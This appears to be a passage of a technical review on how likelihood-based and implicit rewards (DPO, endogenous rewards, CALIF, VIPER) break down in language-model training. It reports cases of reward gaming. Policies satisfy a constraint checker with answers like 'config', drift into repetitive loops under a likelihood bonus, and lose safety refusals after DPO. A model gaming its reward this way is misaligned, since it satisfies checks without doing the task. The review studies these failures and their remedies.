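The theorem shows that a model can rank responses without being able to generate them, and the route experiment shows this happening in an artificial task, but neither shows that it happens with summaries. The route task may also suit implicit rewards unusually well, since a single step between unconnected points is enough to show that a route is invalid. On the other side, the ROUGE-L result fits both explanations. ROUGE-L depends entirely on which words a response contains, so a reward that relied on particular tokens would be at no disadvantage.

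Swamy and colleagues and Razin and colleagues are partly trying to explain different things. The first group mainly wants to know why one training method produces better policies. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may contribute to that, but dispute that it explains implicit rewards' lower ranking accuracy. They have better evidence on ranking, because their account predicts which unfamiliar responses implicit rewards will rank poorly. Writing a correct program is usually harder than checking one, so if the difficulty of generation were the main cause, implicit rewards should do badly on code, but they came out ahead.

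### Rewards from ordinary language models

DPO's implicit reward requires preference comparisons. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a usable reward, which they call the endogenous reward. They interpret the scores behind the model's next-token probabilities as estimates of future reward, then work backwards to the reward for each token. For a token a after a prefix s, it is

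r(s,a) = α log π(a∣s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Here s′ is the prefix with a added, V is a number computed from all the next-token scores at a prefix, and α is a constant. Summing these rewards over a whole response y to a prompt x cancels the intermediate V terms and leaves α log π(y∣x) + V(x). Since V(x) is the same for every response to the prompt, the endogenous reward ranks responses exactly as their total log-likelihood does. If a model's most probable output is an empty reply, that reply also gets the highest reward.

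The theory assumes that the training text came from an expert who writes better responses more often, which rules out target mismatch. It then bounds the error in a predicted preference by αHε/2, where H is the response's length in tokens and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability after any prefix. With α = 1 and H = 400, an ε of 0.05 gives a bound of 10, which is useless because the error in a probability can't exceed 1. Far from the training data, ε could be much larger, so the theorem doesn't usefully limit the effect of estimation error.

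The endogenous reward still did well in tests. Li, Xu and colleagues derived it from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training, and it correctly ranked 70.2% of the pairs in the RM-Bench benchmark. An explicit Skywork reward model scored 70.1%, and a 13-billion-parameter DPO model scored 63.8%. On the hardest pairs, the endogenous reward scored 49.4%, which is about chance, and the Skywork model scored 46.6%.

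However, the reward in these tests differed from the one in the theory by giving each token 7% less weight than the one before, down to a floor of 3% after about 50 tokens. The opening of a response therefore counted far more than the rest, and the V terms no longer cancelled. Because later tokens subtract so little, this weighting probably also weakens log-likelihood's preference for short responses. The result is only indirect evidence about how well plain log-likelihood ranks responses.

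The ranking also depended heavily on the prompt. On comparisons from academic work, accuracy was 76.9% with a system prompt written for that field and 30.4% with one written for entertainment. When the researchers used the endogenous reward to train a mathematics model, with a KL penalty and a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. None of these experiments varied how far the responses were from the scoring model's training data.

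### Changing policies and degenerate text

As a policy changes, its rollouts can become less and less like a frozen reward model's training data. PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that uses implicit rewards, may help. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes PRIME as turning token-level implicit rewards directly into policy updates. Another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), explains that PRIME derives these rewards online from outcome labels alone and adds the outcome rewards to the update.

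If the reward model keeps training on labelled rollouts, its training data will cover more of the responses the policy currently generates. This requires a way to label outcomes. PRIME also trains the policy directly on outcome rewards, so an improvement under PRIME does not by itself show that the implicit rewards were accurate.

Neither Lin and colleagues nor Razin and colleagues scored gibberish, loops or empty replies. Most of their chat and summary pairs contain two fluent responses, so accuracy on these pairs is weak evidence of how a reward model scores degenerate text. A reward model could rank 95% of ordinary pairs correctly and still give its highest reward to a loop that never appears in the test. Another might often misrank two good answers but score gibberish far below both.

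A model trained with DPO can rank recorded responses more accurately while its own responses get worse, so accuracy on recorded pairs can mislead even about the model's ordinary responses. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) tracked DPO training on HH-RLHF as the policy moved away from the reference model. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, while the policy's win rate against the reference model rose and then fell. In a run that used reinforcement learning with a separately learned reward, the reward and the win rate rose together over the range tested.

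## Where does preference optimisation move probability?

DPO's loss depends only on how probable the chosen response is relative to the rejected one, so training can move probability to responses outside the pair. DPO's ranking accuracy can therefore rise while its policy gets worse.

Suppose a reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the only recorded preference is for A over B. The table shows two policies that training could produce, with implicit rewards for β = 0.1.

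| Response | Reference | Policy 1 | Reward 1 | Policy 2 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.23 |
| B (rejected) | 0.4 | 0.009 | −0.38 | 0.0004 | −0.69 |
| C (unseen) | 0.2 | 0.091 | −0.08 | 0.9596 | 0.16 |

Both policies make A 100 times as probable as B, so both have a loss of 0.489, down from 0.693 for the reference model. Policy 1 does what the developers intended. Policy 2 makes the chosen response a tenth as likely as it was before training and gives its highest implicit reward to C, which no annotator has judged. This does no harm if C is a good answer, but if C is an empty reply, the policy will give empty replies 96% of the time, with no effect on the loss or on the ranking of A and B.

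### Rewards without a finite limit

The loss also favours ever larger reward gaps between the two recorded responses, as Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) show in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. Many datasets have only one judgement per pair, and the best fit to a single judgement is a 100% chance that the annotator prefers the chosen response. The Bradley-Terry model reaches 100% only if the reward gap is infinite. With β = 0.1, even a 99% prediction needs a gap of 4.6, so training must multiply the chosen response's odds against the rejected one by about 10²⁰. The pressure to widen the gap fades slowly. It is proportional to the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the rejected response, which is 0.50 at the start of training and still 0.39 for the two policies in the table.

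Fisch and colleagues consider a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair, and a model with a separate parameter for every response. They prove that the loss approaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses' probability goes to zero and each chosen response keeps some probability, however small. Changing β alters how fast training approaches such a policy but not where it ends up. Real networks share parameters between responses, and developers stop training long before the rewards become infinite, so the theorem describes which policies can bring the loss close to its minimum more than which ones training usually produces.

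Their second example is a model that draws each word independently and ignores word order. Suppose its vocabulary has six words, all equally likely at first, and an annotator prefers "the cat sat down" to "the dog sat there". DPO raises the scores of "cat" and "down", lowers those of "dog" and "there", and doesn't change those of "the" and "sat" because both sentences contain them. The probability of the chosen sentence rises from 0.0008 to 0.0017 and then falls. By the time "cat" scores 3 points above "the", it is down to 0.0001, while the probability of "cat cat cat cat" has reached 0.05. The loss improves throughout because the chosen sentence keeps becoming more probable relative to the rejected one, and by this point it is about 160,000 times as probable.

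Fisch and colleagues prove that DPO generally shifts this kind of model toward strings made only of the tokens that most distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. The model did not initially assign too much probability to this degenerate text, so, as with the misranked paraphrases, estimation error need not be the cause. However, a real language model's next-token probabilities depend on the prefix, so the result illustrates a possible mechanism but is only weak evidence about real models.

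Their remedy is reward-model distillation. Developers first fit an explicit reward model to the comparisons, then train the policy so that the gap between two responses' implicit rewards matches the gap between their explicit rewards. The loss is the squared difference:

(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − β log[π(y₁∣x) π_ref(y₂∣x) / (π(y₂∣x) π_ref(y₁∣x))])²

An explicit reward model gives finite scores, so each gap now has a finite target, and overshooting it raises the loss. These targets still don't determine C's probability if the training pairs contain only A and B. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation finds the same policy as reinforcement learning, but only if the pairs cover every possible response. Developers can at least generate more pairs without collecting human labels.

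A more cautious version adds the KL divergence KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference model's responses and grows when the policy makes any of them much less likely than the reference model does. In the three-response example, it is 1.35 for Policy 1 and 3.37 for Policy 2, so adding it favours Policy 1, the intended policy.

The researchers tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts and varied how often annotators appeared to prefer the longer summary in the training data. When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat DPO. On an ordinary dataset of helpful replies, the best distillation method beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons and DPO did so in 64.2%. The small difference suggests that well-tuned DPO usually stays far from the degenerate optimum when the data are not skewed.

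### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Overoptimisation means optimising a learned reward so far that true quality falls. Researchers first studied it with explicit reward models, which a policy can exploit by generating responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, which might seem to prevent this.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it is not. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. Besides DPO, they tested IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log-ratios. They then used GPT-4 to compare each policy's summaries with those in the dataset.

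As policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. When β let the policy move far from the reference, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model moved further and got worse almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline, which fits Fisch and colleagues' analysis because IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one.

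The win rates approximately followed a curve that earlier researchers had fitted to explicit reward models, d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model and a and b are constants. Length explained more of the variation in implicit reward in the smaller models than in the larger ones. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline, so longer summaries did not fully explain it.

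The researchers attribute overoptimisation to preference data that leaves much of the policy undetermined. Each comparison constrains one difference between two log-probabilities, while the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. They illustrated this with a small network that makes three successive choices from three options, giving 27 possible sequences. They trained it on three example sequences, then on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to a few sequences outside that pair, and the pair often lost probability. Repeated DPO runs distributed the probability differently, as expected if many policies fit the same preference equally well.

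Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove a stronger result in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use with an explicit reward model. Every policy PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but PPO cannot find some of the policies that minimise it. In their example, the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and an annotator prefers A to B. DPO can end with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9, while PPO's KL penalty keeps the probability of C at 0.

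The second half of the theorem depends on that zero probability. A language model gives every string a nonzero probability, so an explicit reward model could learn the same rewards as DPO, including a reward for C that is too high. PPO's formal advantage therefore disappears, although the two methods may still find different policies in practice.

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO in a test with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that the comparisons did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probability low. On real tasks, from dialogue to competitive programming, PPO did better than DPO in every experiment. PPO generates responses during training and applies the KL penalty to them, whereas DPO trains only on the recorded responses.

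### When the chosen response loses probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the chosen responses' log-probability falls while the loss improves. This is common and often harmless. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, so those responses resemble its own samples. Over the reference model's samples, the average of log(π/π_ref) is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is never positive. Chosen responses therefore tend to lose probability as soon as the policy changes. In experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, win rates at first improved while the chosen responses lost probability.

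DPO makes the chosen responses more likely for some sets of comparisons, as discussed below. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that used the KL argument to conclude that DPO inevitably lowers their likelihood. That conclusion is too strong because the argument assumes that the chosen responses are typical of the reference model.

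The harm depends on which responses gain probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues studied this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They trained each model on one prompt, with one token as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
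|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

A change from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" can wrongly make it say "Yes". The cause is again the last layer's separate weights for each token. DPO moves the hidden representation in the direction of the chosen token's weights minus the rejected token's, which also raises the probability of any other token whose weights point that way.

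Suppose each token's weights have two parts, one for negation and one for mildness: (2, 1) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 2). One step in that direction changes each token's score by the inner product of its weights with (−1, 2), which is +4 for "Yes", 0 for "No" and −5 for "Never". If "Yes", "No" and "Never" start with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, "Yes" rises to 0.87 and "No" falls to 0.13. The loss still improves, because the odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 17 to about 2,500. Subtracting the weights for "Never" from those for "No" mostly removes the negation they share.

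The same effect can undo safety training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues had two chat models answer unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and trained the models with DPO. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on test prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the training pair were refusals, so the models learned to prefer one refusal to another from pairs that did not compare either with a harmful answer.

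The researchers derived a similarity score from the model's hidden representations to find which comparisons lower the chosen response's log-probability. They sum the representations along each response, take the inner product of the chosen and rejected sums, and subtract the inner product of the chosen sum with itself. On UltraFeedback, training on groups of comparisons with higher scores always reduced the chosen responses' log-probability more, while training on the lowest-scoring groups increased it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these changes.

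For the unsafe prompts, they adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest scores, which more often paired a refusal with a harmful answer. Training on these raised refusal rates. Adding a term to the loss that directly increases the chosen response's likelihood also prevented refusal rates from falling, but raised them less. The effect of filtering is some of the clearest evidence for missing coverage, because changing the comparisons reversed the result with the same starting models and kind of reward.

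### The squeezing effect

Lowering the probability of a rejected response can also raise the probability of whatever output was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect and derive it from the softmax, the function that turns token scores into probabilities. A training step that lowers one token's probability raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable of those tokens gets the largest increase.

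The table shows one large step of this kind for a four-word vocabulary.

| Next word | Before | After pushing down "purple" | After pushing down "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| "a" | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| "one" | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| "purple" | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.013 |

When the step lowers the probability of "purple", which starts at only 0.01, the probability of "the" rises by 0.17. Nearly all of that increase comes from "a" and "one", although neither was rejected. When the step lowers the probability of "the" instead, every other word becomes more likely. The squeezing effect is therefore strongest when the policy was unlikely to write the rejected response, as is often the case when another model or a person wrote it.

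DPO also pushes the chosen response up. Where both responses share a prefix, this upward push cancels the boost that the other words would have received. After the responses diverge, the two pushes apply to different prefixes, so they no longer cancel. The squeezing effect can then occur, but its size in a real network also depends on how much a change at one prefix affects the others.

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 comparisons. They tracked the probability of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and random strings of words. With enough DPO training, all of these became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen response. In one experiment, this total rose from −113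 to −63 over eight passes through the data, as the model put more probability on its most likely tokens.

Ren and Sutherland suggest that this sharpening could explain why models repeat phrases after preference training. This is plausible because the reasoning models described earlier looped more when sampling favoured their most likely tokens. But the total measures how certain the model is at prefixes from recorded responses, not how often its generated text loops. Ren and Sutherland show examples of degenerate responses and report that these were less common with their remedy, but give no rate.

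The remedy was to fine-tune the model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that DPO would no longer push down unlikely text. This made the model slightly worse at first, and it won 47% of comparisons against the usual procedure. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. The judges did not compare degenerate responses, so these figures do not measure how much the remedy reduced repetition.

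DPO can also reduce repetition when the comparisons include examples of it. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) collected about 7,000 prompts on which its models had repeated themselves, and paired the repetitive responses with normal ones. After DPO on these pairs, both the 7-billion-parameter and 29-billion-parameter models repeated themselves much less on prompts that tended to cause the problem. Using log-ratios as rewards therefore does not always lead to loops.

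The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Later work has mostly refined the explanation and proposed ways to weaken the push on rejected responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the squeezing effect in models that handle images and text. It attributes the effect to rejected responses that the model already scores as bad, because the push on them can remain large and noisy even though their loss is small. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to rapid movement in directions where the loss curves steeply, and counters it with a training method that favours flatter regions.

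*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several rollouts for the same prompt. The paper also proposes a score for spotting harmful tokens before each update. The squeezing effect comes from pushing down probabilities through a softmax, so methods without an implicit reward can produce it too.

### Coverage and the chi-squared penalty

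*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) measures how well a dataset covers a policy by averaging π(y∣x)/π_ref(y∣x) over the policy's own responses. This assumes that the reference model wrote the responses that annotators compared. The average is 1 if the policy equals the reference model and grows as the policy concentrates on responses the reference model rarely writes. In the three-response example, it is 2.1 for Policy 1 and 4.6 for Policy 2.

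In theory, a cautious algorithm can do about as well as a good policy if its data cover that policy. An algorithm without such caution needs data that cover every policy it might choose, including bad ones, because any of them could wrongly appear good. Huang and colleagues cite proofs that DPO and PPO need this broader coverage in simplified settings, and work by Song and others (2024) on the limits of the KL penalty.

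The KL penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Suppose the learned reward is correctly 0 for every response except one bad one, which gets 2 instead of 0, and the reference model writes that response once in a million samples. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the bad response's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and writes it 99.8% of the time. The chi-squared divergence averages (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference model's responses, so it penalises large ratios much more heavily. With β times half this divergence in place of the KL penalty, the same reward error makes the bad response only about 21 times as likely as under the reference model, or about once in 48,000 samples.

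Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, combines the two penalties by changing one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with a function that grows faster. They prove that it needs the data to cover only one good policy, under assumptions that include the Bradley-Terry model of human choice. They also show that adding a term for the chosen response's likelihood, which helped with refusals, does not give the same guarantee for general language models. However, the stronger penalty also limits how much training can raise the probability of good responses that the reference model rarely writes.

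The other approach is to collect new judgements on what the policy currently writes. Huang and colleagues point to several studies in which such online feedback reduced overoptimisation, though they consider it too costly for many uses. It also works only if the new pairs contain the right contrast. Policy 2 writes C in 96% of its samples, so if annotators judge random pairs of samples, 92% of pairs will contain C twice and only about 8% will compare C with A. The safety experiment had the same weakness, since the models wrote both responses and most pairs contained two refusals.

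## What happens when a policy is rewarded for text that a fixed model finds likely?

DPO's reward is a ratio of two models' likelihoods, and DPO trains the policy only on recorded responses. A simpler design rewards the policy for writing text that has a high likelihood under a frozen model. This is the most direct test of whether likelihood-based rewards break down far from the training data, because the policy can search beyond recorded responses for text that the frozen model scores too highly.

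Yoon and colleagues ran this test in 2026. Their prompts pair a request with checkable constraints, and the usual reward is the share of constraints that the response satisfies. This reward does not measure whether the response answers the request. One policy trained on it was asked to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. It answered only "config", which passed the check. Much larger models also give such answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, told to include exactly five numbers, returned little more than the digits 0 to 4. Judges gave this 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for its answer to the same request without the constraint.

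### The missing term

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the reward leaves out. For a request x, constraints c and a response y,

p(y∣x,c) = p(c∣y,x) p(y∣x) / p(c∣x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response maximises log p(c∣y,x) + log p(y∣x). The checking program stands in for the first term, but the usual reward leaves out the second, which is the log-probability of the response given the request alone.

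They fill the gap with ℓ, the response's log-likelihood under a frozen copy of the starting policy. The derivation requires the total log-likelihood, but they use the average per token.

The direct bonus adds this score to the checker's reward:

r = r_check + α exp(ℓ), if r_check > 0

Exponentiating the average gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the bonus cannot exceed 0.1. Each prompt had at most five constraints, so satisfying one more was worth at least 0.2.

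Training with this small bonus raised the average log-likelihood of Qwen3-1.7B's responses from −1.50 to −0.68 but lowered their quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, close to the limit of 2,048. The share of two-token sequences that were distinct fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Longer texts naturally repeat more pairs, but multiplying average length by this share gives about 346 distinct pairs per response before training and 297 after it, so the extra 1,200 tokens seem to have added no variety.

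Rewarding the average log-likelihood led to long, repetitive text, as the earlier example of a 400-token loop suggested. As the average rose, the total log-likelihood fell from roughly −730 to −1,140. A reward based on the total would have penalised these loops, but it would also have favoured short answers like "config".

The bonus is worth 0.022 at the average log-likelihood before training and 0.051 at the average after. This difference of about 0.03 may have mattered so much because of the training algorithm, GRPO. In its usual form, GRPO divides the differences in reward between rollouts for the same prompt by their standard deviation. When all eight rollouts satisfy the same constraints, their rewards differ only in the likelihood bonus, and the division scales those tiny differences up to a full-sized update.

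Yoon and colleagues report the direct bonus for only this one small model and one value of α. The experiment shows that the failure can happen in ordinary training, but not how common it is in larger models.

### Rewarding likelihood only within bounds

With the checker's reward alone, the average log-likelihood fell to −5.91 and quality fell to 2.16, as answers shrank to 152 tokens. Likelihood therefore carries information about quality, but quality suffers when likelihood moves far in either direction.

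The researchers' remedy, CALIF, uses two responses that the starting policy writes before training. One answers the full prompt and the other answers the request without its constraints. The frozen model scores both given the request alone, which yields a lower bound ℓ₀ and an upper bound ℓ₁. A rollout whose average log-likelihood falls below ℓ₀ receives only the checker's reward. Between the bounds, it receives a fixed bonus α as well, provided that it satisfies at least one constraint. Above ℓ₁, it receives nothing. (If ℓ₀ happens to exceed ℓ₁, the rollout keeps the checker's reward up to ℓ₁ and gets no bonus.)

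For example, suppose the bounds are −1.8 and −1.2, and a response satisfies two of three constraints. With α = 0.1, its reward is 0.67 at an average log-likelihood of −2.5, 0.77 at −1.5 and zero at −0.7.

These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
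| Checker only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checker and direct bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Removing the lower bound brings back the very short answers. Removing the upper bound lets likelihood and length rise, but much less than the direct bonus does. A fixed bonus does not reward further increases in likelihood once it is safely above the lower bound, whereas the direct bonus always does.

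The upper bound works somewhat like the two-sided test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed for images, which flags likelihoods well above the usual level. The usual level depends on the prompt, so a single cut-off for all prompts could reject good answers. For example, CALIF's answer to a request to explain relativistic speed had a quality score of 7 out of 10, but its average log-likelihood was −0.84, not far below the average for the looping policy.

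Models trained with CALIF satisfied fewer constraints than models trained on the checker alone, but many of the checker's gains came from poor answers. Across five model configurations with up to 8 billion parameters, responses that newly passed the check lost an average of 2.05 quality points with the checker alone and 0.28 with CALIF. Overall quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 with the checker alone and was 4.59 with CALIF.

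The bounds don't measure quality, so a policy can get the bonus for a mediocre answer of ordinary likelihood. When the researchers replaced the likelihood bonus with one based on a stronger model's ratings, Tülu 3 8B scored 5.43 for quality, compared with 5.23 under CALIF, but it satisfied fewer constraints (26.9% compared with 29.8%).

A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute. Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the checker's reward with penalty weights from 0 to 0.05. At 0.05, quality returned to its starting value of 3.98, but the model satisfied only 23.0% of constraints, barely more than before training. The penalty compares the policy with the starting model on the full prompt, so it penalizes changes that would satisfy more constraints. CALIF largely preserved quality even without a KL penalty. None of these runs included the direct bonus, so they don't show whether a stronger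 penalty would have prevented the loops.

### Were the loops unfamiliar to the scoring model?

Yoon and colleagues did not test whether the loops were out-of-distribution for the frozen model, and the answer depends on which part of its training data the loops are compared with. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) notes that people rarely write in cycles, but that training corpora often contain large amounts of repetitive text. Loops are therefore not new to a model trained on such a corpus.

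A repetitive loop can be familiar to a chat model as text but unusual as a response, because the model has probably seen far fewer loops as answers to requests. *Repetition In Repetition Out* measured the share of two-word sequences in a text that repeat earlier ones. When Llama 2 7B always chose its most probable token, this share was 48%. It fell to 15% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses with little repetition, but rose to 54% after fine-tuning on more repetitive instruction data made from Wikipedia.

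Text that is unfamiliar in this way does not always score lower. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports that degenerate outputs, including loops, had surprisingly low perplexity, and concludes that perplexity alone is not enough to detect them.

Target mismatch is the best-supported cause of the loops, because even an accurate model could give a long loop a high average log-likelihood. Estimation error may have contributed in the first few repetitions, but an average over 1,677 tokens doesn't show how those repetitions scored. Scoring the loops with a much better language model would help separate the two causes, because a similar score would suggest that the frozen model's errors did not cause the loops. Missing coverage does not apply, since the reward comes from a frozen model, not from comparisons that could leave it undetermined.

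If the probabilities are roughly right and the problem is maximising them, a policy that learns to match them should do better. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, trained policies to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. In a simple demonstration, they asked a language model for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The model strongly favoured some numbers, with a KL divergence of 3.37 from the uniform distribution. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to give valid numbers but left the distribution highly skewed, while the matching method reduced the divergence to about 0.0001. If the reward were a language model's likelihood, a policy trained this way would write loops only as often as that model does.

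### Earlier rewards for fluency

Researchers had added safeguards to likelihood rewards years before CALIF. In *The Summary Loop*, Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to summarise news articles without example summaries. The reward was five times a coverage score plus a fluency score. Coverage measured how well a second model could fill in keywords removed from the article after reading the summary. Fluency was the summary's log-probability under a frozen GPT-2 model fine-tuned on news, rescaled to roughly between 0 and 1.

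The fluency score was only a rough measure of good writing. People wrote both of these headlines, but one about Carlos Ghosn's first public appearance since his arrest scored 0.75, while one in compressed football jargon scored 0.16. This is target mismatch again, because even a perfect model would assign jargon a lower probability.

During training, the policy began leaving sentences unfinished and using a single template, "X talks with Y about the Z", for every article. The researchers responded by subtracting 2 from the reward of any summary that repeated a three-word sequence, failed to end properly or followed such a template. The penalty was severe, since a typical human-written summary would earn about 2.6 in total. In the final models, 2% of summaries repeated a three-word sequence, 5% failed to end properly and 2.5% followed a template. Because the reward included coverage as well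 as fluency, these faults do not show what rewarding likelihood alone would have done. For instance, the policy earned coverage reward by filling the template with keywords.

*Keep it Simple* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) caps the fluency reward for a policy that rewrites paragraphs in simpler language. A rewrite earns nothing extra for being more likely per token than the original. CALIF goes further by removing the whole reward above its upper bound. *Keep it Simple* also warns that a policy can exploit flaws in a fixed language model, for example by changing capitalisation. It therefore adds a second fluency score from a classifier that keeps learning to tell the policy's latest outputs from human-written paragraphs.

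Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, avoided the problem by never scoring the policy's own text. Their method, GOLD, starts with a model fine-tuned on human-written outputs. It then rewards each token in those outputs according to its probability under a frozen copy of the model, so training puts more weight on likely tokens and less on unusual ones. Pang and He consider the frozen model's probabilities reasonable for scoring human-written text but not everything a policy might write, because the model can give low-quality outputs high probability.

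On a task of writing questions about a passage, GOLD raised the BLEU score from 14.2 to 16.1. A version that rewarded all the human-written outputs equally reached 15.0, so the likelihoods themselves helped. The ordinary model's questions got worse beyond about 14 words, often because they repeated themselves or invented content, while the quality of GOLD's questions stayed fairly stable. Likelihood-based rewards can thus improve a policy when they apply only to text that people wrote. However, GOLD does not reward good outputs missing from the data, and it makes the policy narrower. The policy's perplexity on held-out human questions rose from 29 to 158.

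### Rewards from video models

The effect of unfamiliar inputs is easier to study in robots and game-playing programs, because researchers can control which situations the scoring model has seen. In *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023) trained video models on recordings of expert behaviour. Their method, VIPER, rewards an agent for the log-likelihood of each new frame given the previous ones. Across 28 tasks, agents trained with VIPER often performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true task reward.

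Escontrela and colleagues recognised that the most likely video might be one that an expert would never produce. They therefore aimed to minimise the reverse KL from the agent's videos to the model's, which adds an entropy term to the likelihood reward. In practice, they replaced the entropy term with an exploration bonus, without which the agent's behaviour collapsed.

The video model gave motionless sequences high likelihood, so the trained policies rarely moved, which is the closest parallel to a textual loop. The researchers think this happened partly because the expert robots accelerated slowly and the camera's frame rate was high, so consecutive frames were nearly identical. If so, the model's predictions of little change were accurate, and the cause was target mismatch. Using only every fourth frame helped.

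VIPER's results on unfamiliar situations were mixed. Random behaviour, which the expert videos did not contain, consistently received low rewards. When a robot arm performed a task that the model had seen only another arm perform, the rewards were still useful, and an agent learned the task from them. In the video game Pong, however, the expert recordings always showed the opponent with a score of zero. Once the opponent had scored, the rewards became noisier and the agent played more erratically. Hiding the scoreboard from the video model generally made the learned policies more stable. The displayed score doesn't affect how to play, so this is good evidence that the reward became unreliable outside the video model's training data. Unlike with the pictures of house numbers, though, the rewards did not become systematically too high.

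*Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) later tested VIPER on seven simulated robot tasks and found that good behaviour can score too low. VIPER's rewards dropped markedly on expert videos unlike those in its training data, even though the robots in both sets behaved optimally. The researchers attribute the drop to the video model's limited accuracy, which would make this estimation error. Target mismatch is also possible, because even a perfect model of the training videos might give low probability to successful behaviour that they never show.

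Their alternative rewards the agent for reaching situations in which a frozen video model is confident about the next frame, whatever that frame is. This score was near its best value on the unfamiliar expert videos. The full method, which adds an exploration bonus and a signal for completing the task, beat the best competing methods by 38% and 35% on two sets of robot tasks. However, a motionless scene is also easy to predict, so rewarding confidence alone could still encourage an agent to do nothing.

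## Why does distillation from a teacher's probabilities sometimes collapse?

On-policy distillation also uses a frozen model to score the policy's text, but it subtracts the policy's log-probability from each score. The best possible policy is then a copy of the frozen model, so the incentive to write only the most probable text should disappear. In some runs, however, the policy has still ended up repeating text in loops.

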